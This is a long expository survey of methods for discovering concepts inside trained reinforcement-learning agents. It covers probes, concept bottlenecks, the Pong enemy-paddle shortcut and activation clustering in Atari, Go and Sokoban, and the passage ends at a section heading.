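# Discovering concepts from an agent's internals instead of specifying them in advance

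## How a list of concepts chosen in advance limits what can be found

Concept discovery methods explain trained artificial agents, such as programs that play video games or steer robots, using concepts drawn from the agent's behaviour or from the numbers its neural network computes. More commonly, a researcher lists the concepts that ought to matter for a task and then checks which of them the agent responds to. This works well when the list is good, but if the list omits what the agent really depends on, the check still returns an answer, which can look reasonable. In a well-documented example from the simple video game Pong, agents with excellent scores turned out to be following the wrong object.

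### Policies, concepts, probes and bottlenecks

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into an action. The policy here is usually a neural network, which works in layers, and the numbers an internal layer computes for a given input are that layer's activations. Activations have no labels, so an activation of 0.7 might relate to the ball, the score display, or something no person would think to mention.

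A concept is a property of situations or behaviour that people can use to describe what a policy responds to, for example "the ball is above the paddle". Mathematically, it is a function that assigns a value to each state of the environment. An explanation's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts available for it.

Researchers use concepts in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small supervised model that predicts a chosen concept from the agent's activations, without changing the agent. The researcher labels many inputs with the concept's value, records the network's activations on them, and fits a classifier. A linear probe computes a score w·h for each possible value of the concept, where h is the vector of activations and w is a vector of weights learned for that value, and predicts the value with the highest score. If the probe does well on activations and a similar probe does badly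 on the raw input, the network has probably computed the concept.

A concept bottleneck is part of the agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes it as two functions in sequence. The first, g, turns an input x into a list c of concept values, and the second, f, computes the output from c alone, so in principle f cannot use anything missing from c. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component can predict a concept well and still encode other information. A bottleneck with learned components may therefore pass more information to f than its labels suggest.

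### What a fixed vocabulary cannot separate

Let g(s) be the list of concept values in state s. Any explanation stated in those concepts is a function of g(s), so if g(s) = g(s′) for two states s and s′, it gives the same account of both, even if the agent moves up in s and down in s′. More data, a better classifier or a deeper decision tree won't help, because the explanation would still have only g(s) as input. This is vocabulary circularity, in which an explanation built from concepts chosen in advance can confirm or deny those concepts but can't identify one outside the list.

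Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the same fact costs a policy that has to act through its concepts. Their basic condition is that states with different best actions need different concept values. To measure how badly a vocabulary falls short, they use Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The abstraction error of g is the largest gap in Q between any two states that g merges:

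ε(g) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all pairs with g(s) = g(s′).

The best policy restricted to g then falls short of the best unrestricted policy by at most 2ε(g)/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. At a typical γ of 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε(g), so it is useful for ranking vocabularies but of little use for estimating the actual loss.

Their worked example is small enough to check by hand. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. States 1 and 3 pay a reward of 1 per step; states 2 and 4 pay nothing. Give the agent the single concept "the number is even" and it can stay on odd states and step off even ones, for an average return of 9.5. Give it "the number is divisible by 3" instead, and states 1, 2 and 4 all have the same concept value, so the agent must do the same thing in all three.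 Staying would strand it in 2 or 4. It has to move, which means walking away from the reward in state 1, and the return drops to 9.1. (The figures fit a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state.)

In that setting, the damage is at least visible in the score, but an explanation of an existing agent can be wrong without any such sign. If g merges states that the agent treats differently, and those states rarely come up in ordinary operation, an explanation built on g will match the agent's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about its cause.

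Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, wanted people and AI systems to communicate through a shared set of symbols, but warned that algorithms using such a set must allow for relevant concepts being missing from it. The system would then have to work with a person to identify and learn the missing concepts, and they expected that even detecting the gap could be tricky. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the stronger premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human word. Their examples include chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that grandmasters later learned. They also describe a confirmation bias in which researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and tend to accept a rough match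 as the real thing.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe anything, given enough words, but argue that a concept which takes a paragraph to state is too clumsy to reason with. A list can also omit concepts that are easy to state. In Pong, the concept that mattered was the height of the opponent's paddle, and it was missing from the list.

### The Pong shortcut

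In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The reinforcement-learning agent controls one paddle and the game's code controls the other, called the "enemy". Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on Pong and eight other Atari games using a design they call Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which choose each action in three steps.

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with their properties: class, current and previous position, orientation, colour. In the experiments a tool called OCAtari read these from the game's memory, so the list was close to perfect.
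2. A set of relation functions, written by the designers, computes further values from the objects. The functions include distance along each axis, speed, velocity, and where an object's path will meet another object.
3. An action selector picks the move. It starts as a small neural network, trained on the relation values for 20 million frames. An algorithm called VIPER then distils it into a decision tree, a sequence of threshold tests that a person can read.

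The designers choose the whole vocabulary. *CDE* (2025), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, criticizes SCoBots and two related systems for needing semantic concepts defined beforehand, and notes that the right concepts may change from one environment to the next. SCoBots still played Pong well despite this restriction, averaging 17.2 points, compared with 16.4 for a conventional deep network trained on pixels and 14.6 for a human reference player.

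Delfosse and colleagues then read the tree and found that, in the Pong state they examined, the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's code makes the enemy paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. To measure how closely the enemy paddle tracks the ball, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6% by Pearson's measure, 99.5% by Spearman's and 96.4% by Kendall's, so lining up with the enemy works almost as well as lining up with the ball. The enemy's position is therefore a shortcut, a cue that works in training but that nobody intended the agent to use.

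To test this reading, they altered the game. In one version, NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. SCoBots trained on standard Pong fell to the level of random play there, and so did the deep agents trained on pixels. The result for the deep agents is more troubling because there was already an explanation of their behaviour that seemed fine. Importance maps, also called saliency maps, mark the parts of the image that most affect a network's decision. For the deep agents, they marked the player's paddle, the ball and the enemy, as one would hope for a competent player. The maps located the decisive pixels, including the enemy's, but didn't show how the network used them.

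To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both standard Pong and NoEnemy. In a separate experiment, they gave agents an extra reward based on the distance between paddle and ball, and observed that these agents did not rely on the enemy either.

Neuwirth and Riley had reported evidence of this problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. They had built their own version of Pong for an interactive exhibit. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball frequently reached 21 points, but the same agents did no better than random against a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra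 indicator of where the ball was. They reached this explanation by changing the opponent, without a concept list or a readable policy. SCoBots added a policy in which the dependence could be read directly, a measurement of the correlation, and a targeted test.

Later work suggests the shortcut is common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of deep agent on LazyEnemy, a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Scores range from −21, a total loss, to 21, a perfect win.

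| Agent | Standard Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA, which has a different network architecture from the others, barely changed, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So an agent can learn the shortcut because of the near-perfect correlation in the game, but it won't necessarily do so, and we can't tell what a particular agent has learned from the game alone.

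Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive lists of objects instead of pixels. These agents coped well with colour changes, but their performance still dropped sharply under most gameplay changes. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. So an object vocabulary makes some shortcuts easier to see but does not by itself stop an agent from learning them.

### Curing a policy is different from explaining one

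Removing the enemy from the vocabulary fixed the SCoBot, but leaving misleading concepts out of a vocabulary makes explanations of an agent worse. This last claim is an inference from the Pong case that Delfosse and colleagues did not test.

In a SCoBot, the action selector receives only concept values. If a designer deletes the enemy from the list of concepts and retrains the agent, no value carrying the enemy's position reaches the selector, so the policy cannot depend on it. The leak that Almudévar and colleagues describe is unlikely here, because the values are coordinates and distances computed by fixed functions. Delfosse and colleagues also left out the "residual" channel that some concept-based agents use to pass extra unlabelled information to the action selector. With such a channel, the enemy's position could still have reached the selector.

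Now suppose the policy is a deep network already trained on pixels, and somebody fits a decision tree to imitate it and so explain it. Removing the enemy from the concepts the tree can use doesn't change the network, which still uses the enemy's position as a shortcut. The fitting procedure will instead select the height of the ball, which predicts the network's moves well because it is nearly equal to the enemy's height. The tree will agree with the network almost all the time, and a person reading it will wrongly conclude that the agent follows the ball.

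Pong gives an example of vocabulary circularity. A vocabulary with no concept for the enemy assigns the same values to an ordinary frame and to the same frame with the enemy hidden. The network returns the ball in one case and misses it in the other, but no decision tree that uses only that vocabulary can reflect the difference.

One published experiment comes close to showing how little ordinary play would reveal. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distil trained networks into decision trees written as short Python programs. Their method, INTERPRETER, runs the current tree in the game, records the actions the network would have taken in the states the tree visits, and refits the tree to those actions, for ten rounds of 10,000 steps. The Pong program used the enemy's height in one of its six tests.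 When Kohler and colleagues replaced that variable with the ball's height, without retraining, the program did equally well on standard Pong and no longer collapsed on LazyEnemy.

This repair is simple and takes less work than training again. However, a program that reads the enemy and one that reads the ball earned equivalent scores in the standard game, so a good score there would not have exposed a mistaken explanation. The edit also changes only the program, so anyone who reads the corrected program and then deploys the original network still has an agent that follows the enemy.

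Studying the frames where the tree and the network disagree seems unlikely to reveal the shortcut to anyone who doesn't already suspect it. The enemy lags slightly behind the ball, so a tree built without the enemy as a concept should disagree with the network on a few frames. But a small tree disagrees with a large network for many reasons, and an analyst could easily attribute these few disagreements to the tree's limited size.

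An auditor therefore needs suspicious concepts in the vocabulary, including those a trainer would be right to remove. But nobody can include a concept they never thought of. Kohler and colleagues give two examples of missing concepts. In the submarine game Seaquest, a tree cannot use the oxygen level if the list of symbols omits it, and in Ms. Pac-Man, the object extractor can treat the maze walls as background.

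### What designers' lists have found

A vocabulary chosen by designers did, however, expose the Pong shortcut, because it was broad and fairly indiscriminate. The designers listed every object and applied a general-purpose distance function to pairs of them, including the two paddles, a pair that a Pong expert would probably have removed as irrelevant. The tree that revealed the problem came from an "unguided" agent, trained before anybody pruned the list. For the "guided" versions, Delfosse and colleagues removed the concepts they considered unimportant, which in Pong meant the enemy. If they had pruned the list first, their agent would have played properly, and the flaw in everyone else's deep agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. This is a reason to start with a generous list and inspect what the agent learns before pruning it. Selecting concepts automatically does little to reduce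 the dependence on the initial list if the algorithm picks from a fixed bank of human-interpretable concepts, as in the method of Raman and colleagues.

A stronger case for choosing concepts in advance comes from a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. One wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent with no explicit model of the game had learned to plan. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that kept 32 activations for each square of the grid and updated them three times before each move.

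They first decided what a plan would consist of, writing that "we must specify concepts we expect the agent to plan with". They chose two concepts. For each square, Agent Approach Direction records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if it won't. Box Push Direction records the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, or "never" if none will be. Both describe future events, so the researchers could assign the labels only after watching a whole episode.

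Linear probes predicted both concepts from the activations at a single square far better than similar probes could from the raw board. Each probe had only 160 parameters, for 32 activations and five possible values, which is too few to do much planning itself. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan decoded from its activations became steadily more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to search.

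A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so they also intervened, changing a concept's value inside the network to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They built two types of level, 200 of each, and gave every level a short solution and a longer one. To steer the agent onto the longer route, they added the weight vector that the probe had learned for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for a suitable direction where the longer route begins. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the longer route.

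This worked in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of cases at layers one, two and three for the agent's own path, and in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% for the path of a box. Vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded in at most about a third of cases. The box results at the first layer are modest, but the overall pattern is hard to explain unless the agent acts on these representations.

This is much better evidence than the importance maps provided for Pong. Bush and colleagues probably could not have designed the interventions without a precise hypothesis, but that hypothesis also limited what they could find. They conclude that the agent encodes "at least" two concepts relevant to planning, and the probes for those two cannot show whether there is a third. A negative result would also have been much harder to interpret than a positive one, because the agent might not have been planning,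 or it might have been planning with concepts that nobody had thought to label.

### Six choices to check

Drawing concepts from the agent means no one has to list them first. But people still make many other decisions, and any of these can reintroduce the designer's expectations. Six questions apply to every method, whether or not it starts from a list.

1. Who chose the data? A method can separate two cues only if the data contain situations in which they come apart. Ordinary games of Pong contain almost none for the enemy and the ball.
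2. Who chose the layer? Bush and colleagues could decode their concepts about equally well from all three layers, yet the box interventions succeeded far more often at the third than at the first. A study of one layer would have given a different impression of how much the concept matters.
3. Who chose the objective? Fitting a probe means predicting labels, and fitting an explanatory tree means matching a network's moves. Neither objective favours the true cause over a cue that is 99% correlated with it.
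4. Who chose the number of concepts? A short list is easier to read, but it merges more states. The Sokoban study had two concepts, while SCoBots started from five kinds of property and eight relation functions.
5. Who chose which concepts to inspect? Somebody had to look at the Pong tree, notice the distance between the paddles and find it odd. When a method returns thousands of candidates, most of them will never get that attention.
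6. Who chose the names? In the Sokoban study each name came with a definition before there was any result. A concept that comes out of an algorithm has no name until a person or a language model supplies one, and somebody who expects a Pong agent to follow the ball could easily write "ball height" beside a quantity that is really the height of the enemy's paddle.

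## Clustering an agent's activations into discrete states and behaviours

The simplest way to find concepts in an agent is to group the situations it encounters by its activations. Each group, or cluster, is a candidate concept, and a person examines its members to work out what they have in common. The groups are often easy to recognise, but showing that the agent uses them is much harder. Some impressive results depend on a weak opponent or on a game that never varies.

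### The procedure

1. Record. The trained agent plays, and the researcher saves the activations of one layer at every step, together with the frame and the action. Each step becomes a point x with one coordinate per unit in the layer, usually between 64 and 512 of them.
2. Choose a distance between points and a number of clusters, K. Most studies use ordinary straight-line distance, often after compressing the activations to fewer dimensions.
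3. Fit. The standard algorithm, k-means, looks for clusters C₁, …, C_K with centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster:

   Σᵢ Σ_{x ∈ Cᵢ} ‖x − μᵢ‖², with i running from 1 to K.

K-means starts from random centres, then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its points, until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres, but the final clusters depend on where the centres started. A researcher then looks at the frames in each cluster, or at their average, and describes what they share. To test a cluster, the researcher interferes with it and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

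The k-means objective has no term for the agent's actions, so k-means can put two states with similar activations in the same cluster even if they call for opposite moves.

### Maps of deep Q-networks

Early work studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q(s, a) for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) trained DQNs on three Atari games and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 states per game. They drew these states as a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They coloured the map by hand-written features, such as the position of the ball, and picked out clusters by eye.

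In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets trapped above the wall. Three clusters on the map corresponded to digging the tunnel, and once the agent entered them, it stayed until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster contained states in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent valued these states as highly as the other tunnel states. This is a small success for discovery, because nobody would have included that bug in a list of Breakout concepts written in advance.

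Zahavy and Baram next used an algorithm to find the clusters instead of picking them out by eye. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) ran k-means on three numbers for each state: its two map coordinates and the DQN's value estimate. They changed the assignment step so that a point joins the cluster whose centre is closest to a window of points before and after it, which discourages rapid switching between clusters. They then treated each cluster as one state of a much smaller decision process, and each transition between clusters as a skill.

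They tried 15 to 25 clusters because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They chose among the candidates using four criteria, including how tight the clusters were and how well the small process reproduced the DQN's values. The winning model beat 10,000 models built from random clusters on every criterion. This is a weak test, because random clusters ignore the activations, so almost any grouping of neighbouring points should beat them.

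In a second, more useful test, Baram and colleagues compared the transitions between clusters in a new game with those in the agent's best and worst earlier games, and stopped the game if it looked more like the worst. In Breakout, the games they allowed to finish averaged 400 points, against 293 for all games. The gain was 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. These gains came from discarding games that were going badly, not from better play, but the clusters evidently carried enough information to help predict which games would score poorly. Baram and colleagues also conceded that the skills they found were "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method".

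A toy example from Zahavy and colleagues shows how much clustering depends on the representation. An agent walks through a maze to a ball and then back to the start. Clustering its positions merges the two journeys because they use the same corridors. The researchers separated them by mirroring the coordinates of the return journey, and the clusters then matched the two skills. This fix required knowing beforehand that having reached the ball mattered. The researchers argue that a DQN learns a suitable representation without such help, and the tunnel clusters support this, although the evidence comes from only three games.

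Changing the random seed or dropping half the states can make a t-SNE map look very different. The software described in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) can draw these maps, but each one covers a single agent, and it is unclear how to place two independently trained agents on the same map.

### Sixty-four clusters on a small Go board

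Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, clustered activations directly, without first making a map. He trained three agents to play Go on a 7×7 board against GnuGo, an open-source Go program. Two learned by reinforcement, one using the PPO algorithm and the other using DQN, with about a third as much training as the PPO agent. The third learned by imitating GnuGo's moves. Each agent's encoder, the part of the network that processes the board, turned the position into 128 activations.

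After training, Pravetz froze the encoder, collected activations from play, and ran k-means on them with K = 64. He then trained a new policy whose only input was the index of the nearest cluster. This very strict concept bottleneck did not appear to reduce performance. With the PPO agent's encoder, the new policy won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

He tested the clusters in two ways. First, he replaced the cluster number in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn, and the policy's move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. Second, he made the policy play a random legal move whenever a particular cluster came up, for 500 games per cluster. Without this interference, the policy won every game.

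| Cluster | Share of states | Win rate with random moves in that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

No other cluster cost more than 5 percentage points. So the cluster that came up most often, C47, mattered far less than C16, and anyone who inspected clusters in order of size would have started with the wrong one. (Pravetz describes 51.8% as near the level of random play, but his random player won only 3.5% of its games.)

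The 69.4% figure measures how often two clusters lead to different moves in the new policy. That policy sees only the cluster number, so changing the number was bound to change many of its moves. The figure doesn't show whether the original PPO agent, which can use all 128 activations, divides positions up in this way. In the Sokoban study, by contrast, Bush and colleagues changed activations inside the agent they wanted to explain.

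The clusters also depend on the random seed, as sparse dictionaries do. Pravetz repeated the fit with three seeds on the same activations and compared the resulting clusterings. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two clusterings agree on which pairs of positions belong together, was 0.214, where 1 means identical clusterings and about 0 means chance agreement. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much knowing a position's cluster in one run reduces uncertainty about its cluster in another, was 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1.

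Pravetz concludes from the higher figure that the structure is stable and only the labels are arbitrary. This seems too generous. Renumbering the clusters doesn't affect either measure, so arbitrary labels can't explain the low ARI. NMI also isn't corrected for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters. The runs seem to share some coarse structure, but many positions are grouped with different ones from run to run. We therefore can't assume that another seed would produce anything like C16.

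### Winning 98% of games with one cluster

The imitation agent's encoder put every position that came up in play into the same cluster. Its new policy therefore received the same input on every turn and could not respond to the board, yet it won 98% of its games. Pravetz calls this a constant-action strategy. Since a player can't place a stone on an occupied point, the policy presumably ranks the points in a fixed order and plays the first legal one.

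The result was not specific to one encoder. Pravetz also tried to transfer strategies between agents by matching their clusters. One matching method mapped all 64 of the PPO agent's clusters to a single DQN cluster, and the resulting policy, which again ignored the board, won 97.2% of its games. GnuGo's difficulty setting, designed for full-size boards, made no consistent difference at this board size.

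A policy with effectively one concept does as well against this opponent as a policy with 64, so a high win rate is no evidence that a policy uses its concepts. The result for C16 is also harder to interpret, because random moves in those positions lose games but would probably hurt the constant strategy too. An opponent that punishes fixed play would make a much better test.

The transfer results have the same problem. Pravetz's main method pairs the clusters of two agents one to one to maximise the total similarity of their centres, then uses the first agent's policy with the second agent's encoder. This combination won 69.5% of games when transferring from PPO to DQN and 76.4% from the imitation agent to DQN, compared with 9.2% without matching. Pravetz credits the second result to the imitation agent's expert teacher. But that agent's policy had learned to use only one cluster, so it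 had little strategy to transfer for the other 63. It seems at least as likely that the policy kept its fixed preferences after the transfer and that these were again enough to beat GnuGo.

The same procedure failed on Breakout. The PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life, but only 0.3 when its policy was restricted to 64 clusters, the same as random play. The DQN agent's score fell from 9.8 to 0.5. Pravetz's explanation is that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters don't preserve, so frames that need opposite moves end up in the same cluster. This is consistent with the tidy Breakout clusters of Zahavy and colleagues, because a cluster can correspond to digging a tunnel and still contain frames that need different paddle moves.

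### Grouping stretches of play

Clustering stretches of play is an alternative if single moments leave out too much. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) did this for Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They ran the agent from 100 starting states and tracked the path of its 64 activations over each episode. The TRACLUS algorithm then cut each path wherever its direction changed sharply and clustered the pieces.

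Clustering the raw activations gave 17 clusters, several of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. Compressing the activations to 13 dimensions first gave 42 clusters, most of them cleaner. In one cluster, the car accelerated towards the goal without enough energy to reach it, then rolled back. Forcing a single step to the left at the start of one such episode raised its reward from 17 to 22, and a similar correction raised another episode's reward from 37 to 41. These gains are from individual episodes, and Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found the faults without clustering.

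In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) used Procgen, a set of games that generate a new level for each episode. They wanted to rule out clusters that form simply because states look alike, which can happen in Atari games because the scenery is fixed. Together with the policy, they trained a small network that reduces the agent's activations to two dimensions and assigns each state to one of eight clusters. Once trained, the network gives the same map every time, unlike t-SNE.

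In the game Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges towards a mushroom at the far right. The clusters matched recognisable behaviours, such as making small jumps or preparing to leap to a higher ledge. Fifteen human evaluators watched clips from three games and gave the clusters average scores between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for consistency and helpfulness.

The clusters also revealed what looks like a shortcut. The agent entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one episode with the wall in view but no mushroom, it stayed in that cluster for a long time while wandering back and forth on a ledge. Zhang and colleagues inferred the shortcut from a few episodes and did not test it by removing the wall. Still, researchers who looked only for concepts chosen in advance, such as "mushroom", "ledge" and "enemy", would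 have missed this kind of lead.

It is less clear how much of this structure existed before the module was added. The paper presents the clustering as something deep reinforcement learning does by itself, but its t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no distinct clusters, and its training objective encourages dense ones. The module also feeds the cluster number back into the policy. Agents trained with the module scored about as well as ordinary ones, but they are not the same agents that somebody might want to explain.

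Some methods cluster behaviour using only concepts that their designers specified in advance. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius et al., 2022) groups whole episodes of the strategy game StarCraft II, but first describes each episode using true-or-false features that the researchers chose. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman et al., 2023) mainly clusters sentences such as "The door is open", which its software generates from templates. Both methods can reveal unexpected combinations of known concepts, but they can't find a concept that the features or templates leave out.

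### Extracting machines from agents with memory

Recurrent policies carry memory from one step to the next, so their behaviour depends on both the current observation and that memory. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) turned such policies into finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

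They trained two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, one for the memory and one for the processed observation. The compressed version used only the values −1, 0 and 1, so it formed a discrete code. They inserted both autoencoders into the original policy and, where performance suffered, trained the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities. Each distinct memory code seen during play became a state, and a standard algorithm then merged logically equivalent states.

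On artificial tasks where Koul and colleagues knew the correct machine, they recovered it in 11 of 12 settings. The machines they extracted for Atari were surprisingly small. The one for a perfect Pong policy had three states and ten observation symbols. Its next state depended only on the current observation, which suggests that the policy reacted to the screen and used no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation symbol each, so those policies ignored the screen, and the Freeway agent went up at every step.

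Breakout was again difficult. The original network scored 773, while the machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machines never pressed it. The autoencoders had reconstructed those rare states badly. Reconstruction error is averaged over the recorded states, so an event that happens once per game barely affects it, even if half the score depends on that event.

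In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) later concluded that the small machines were misleading. The merging step preserves the machine's logic but ignores meaning, and a single state in the small Pong machine covered frames that had nothing obvious in common. They therefore returned to the full machine, which had nearly 400 states for Pong, and collapsed only the stretches without branches. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

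The Pong machine that Danesh and colleagues examined had one decision point, which the agent reached once per rally. The frames that led to different branches were almost identical, and they differed because the ball starts from a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. The researchers suspected the choice was unnecessary, so they removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. The resulting Pong policy played a fixed sequence of moves, without using the screen as input, and still won 21–0.

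Pong first seemed to need no memory, but it turned out that a policy could play it entirely from memory. Both descriptions fit the score because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same game. The unpruned policies did respond to the screen in most of the games, but they didn't need to. Besides following the ball or the enemy's paddle, as discussed earlier, a Pong agent in a deterministic version could be following a fixed sequence of moves.

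Observations start to matter when the environment varies. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole from random starting positions, two decision points remained after pruning, and both had sensible rules based on the pole's speed and angle. On Lunar Lander, pruning removed few of the roughly 200 decision points, and the machine was hard to summarise. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states, and the method did not produce a readable machine.

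### Finding subgoals inside a frozen network

A more recent method looks for lasting behaviours inside a network and tests them there. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) used tasks in which an agent must visit coloured locations in a given order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. They first trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents, without giving it the experts' goals, and then froze its weights.

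They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer the first. At each step t, it holds a code zₜ, which determines a linear change to the activations halfway through the frozen network. A gate βₜ between 0 and 1 decides whether to keep the old code or adopt a new proposal z̃ₜ:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.

The behaviour continues while the gate is near 0 and switches when it is near 1. The training objective rewards predicting the expert's actions and penalises passing too much information through the code, and a weight α sets the balance. During training, the metacontroller has access to the whole episode, including future steps.

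The metacontroller learned to keep its gate almost shut and open it only when the expert changed subgoal, even though it was never given the boundaries between subgoals. The codes corresponded to behaviours such as "go to blue" and still worked in new layouts. Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to choose among codes instead of individual movements. This solved longer tasks on which standard fine-tuning made no progress in a million episodes.

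This is stronger evidence than the Go interventions, because using the codes to change the frozen network's activations produces purposeful behaviour. The objective also includes the agent's actions, which k-means doesn't use. However, the method is sensitive to its setup. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again. With the first network frozen, subgoals appeared only within a range of α values. The designers had also built the tasks out of subgoals, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a structure where one exists, but most tasks don't come with a known set of subgoals to compare against.

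### One cluster per state

Ordinary clustering puts each state in exactly one cluster, so it represents combinations of properties poorly. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 possible combinations, and 64 clusters are only enough for six properties. In Seaquest, where the player collects divers and must surface for air, the map of Zahavy and colleagues separated states both by oxygen level and by whether the agent had a diver. If a state with low oxygen and a diver is grouped with the other diver states, no single cluster contains all the low-oxygen states. If it gets its own cluster, the clustering doesn't show that it shares a property with each of the other two groups.

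Clusters can also reflect what the screen looks like. Some of the Seaquest clusters consisted of frames in which the oxygen bar was flickering, and others separated stages of the animation that plays when the submarine is destroyed. The network's activations do reflect these differences, but the agent probably has nothing left to decide during the animation.

### The six choices in clustering

1. Data. Most of these studies recorded the agent's own play, which repeats the same situations. Koul and colleagues mixed in random actions 30% of the time for their Atari agents to get more variety. Clustering ordinary Pong would still put "ball high" and "enemy high" in the same cluster.
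2. Layer. The usual choice is the last hidden layer, just before the action. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode subgoals from the middle of their network onwards, but steering worked best in the middle. A layer that is good for reading concepts may be a poor place to test them.
3. Objective. Distances depend on scale, so stretching one coordinate changes the clusters. Baram and colleagues gave the value estimate the same spread as each map coordinate, which was a decision about how much value should count.
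4. Number of clusters. In a shorter training run, Pravetz's transferred policy won 76% of games with K = 32 and none with K = 128, while direct play was best at 8 and 64. The best K depended on what he wanted the clusters for. Sequeira and colleagues let a score for cluster separation choose the number, but somebody still has to choose the score.
5. Inspection. With 64 clusters, it is practical to test every one, as Pravetz did, and so to find an important cluster that isn't the largest. With eight, a person can watch clips from all of them, although Zhang and colleagues found that a few of their eight had two meanings.
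6. Names. Zhang and colleagues showed their evaluators a description of each cluster and asked whether the clips matched it, which is easier than asking people to describe the clips unprompted. Pravetz gave his clusters only numbers. C16 was worth almost half the games, and he does not say what its positions have in common.

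## Splitting activations into additive parts and concept directions

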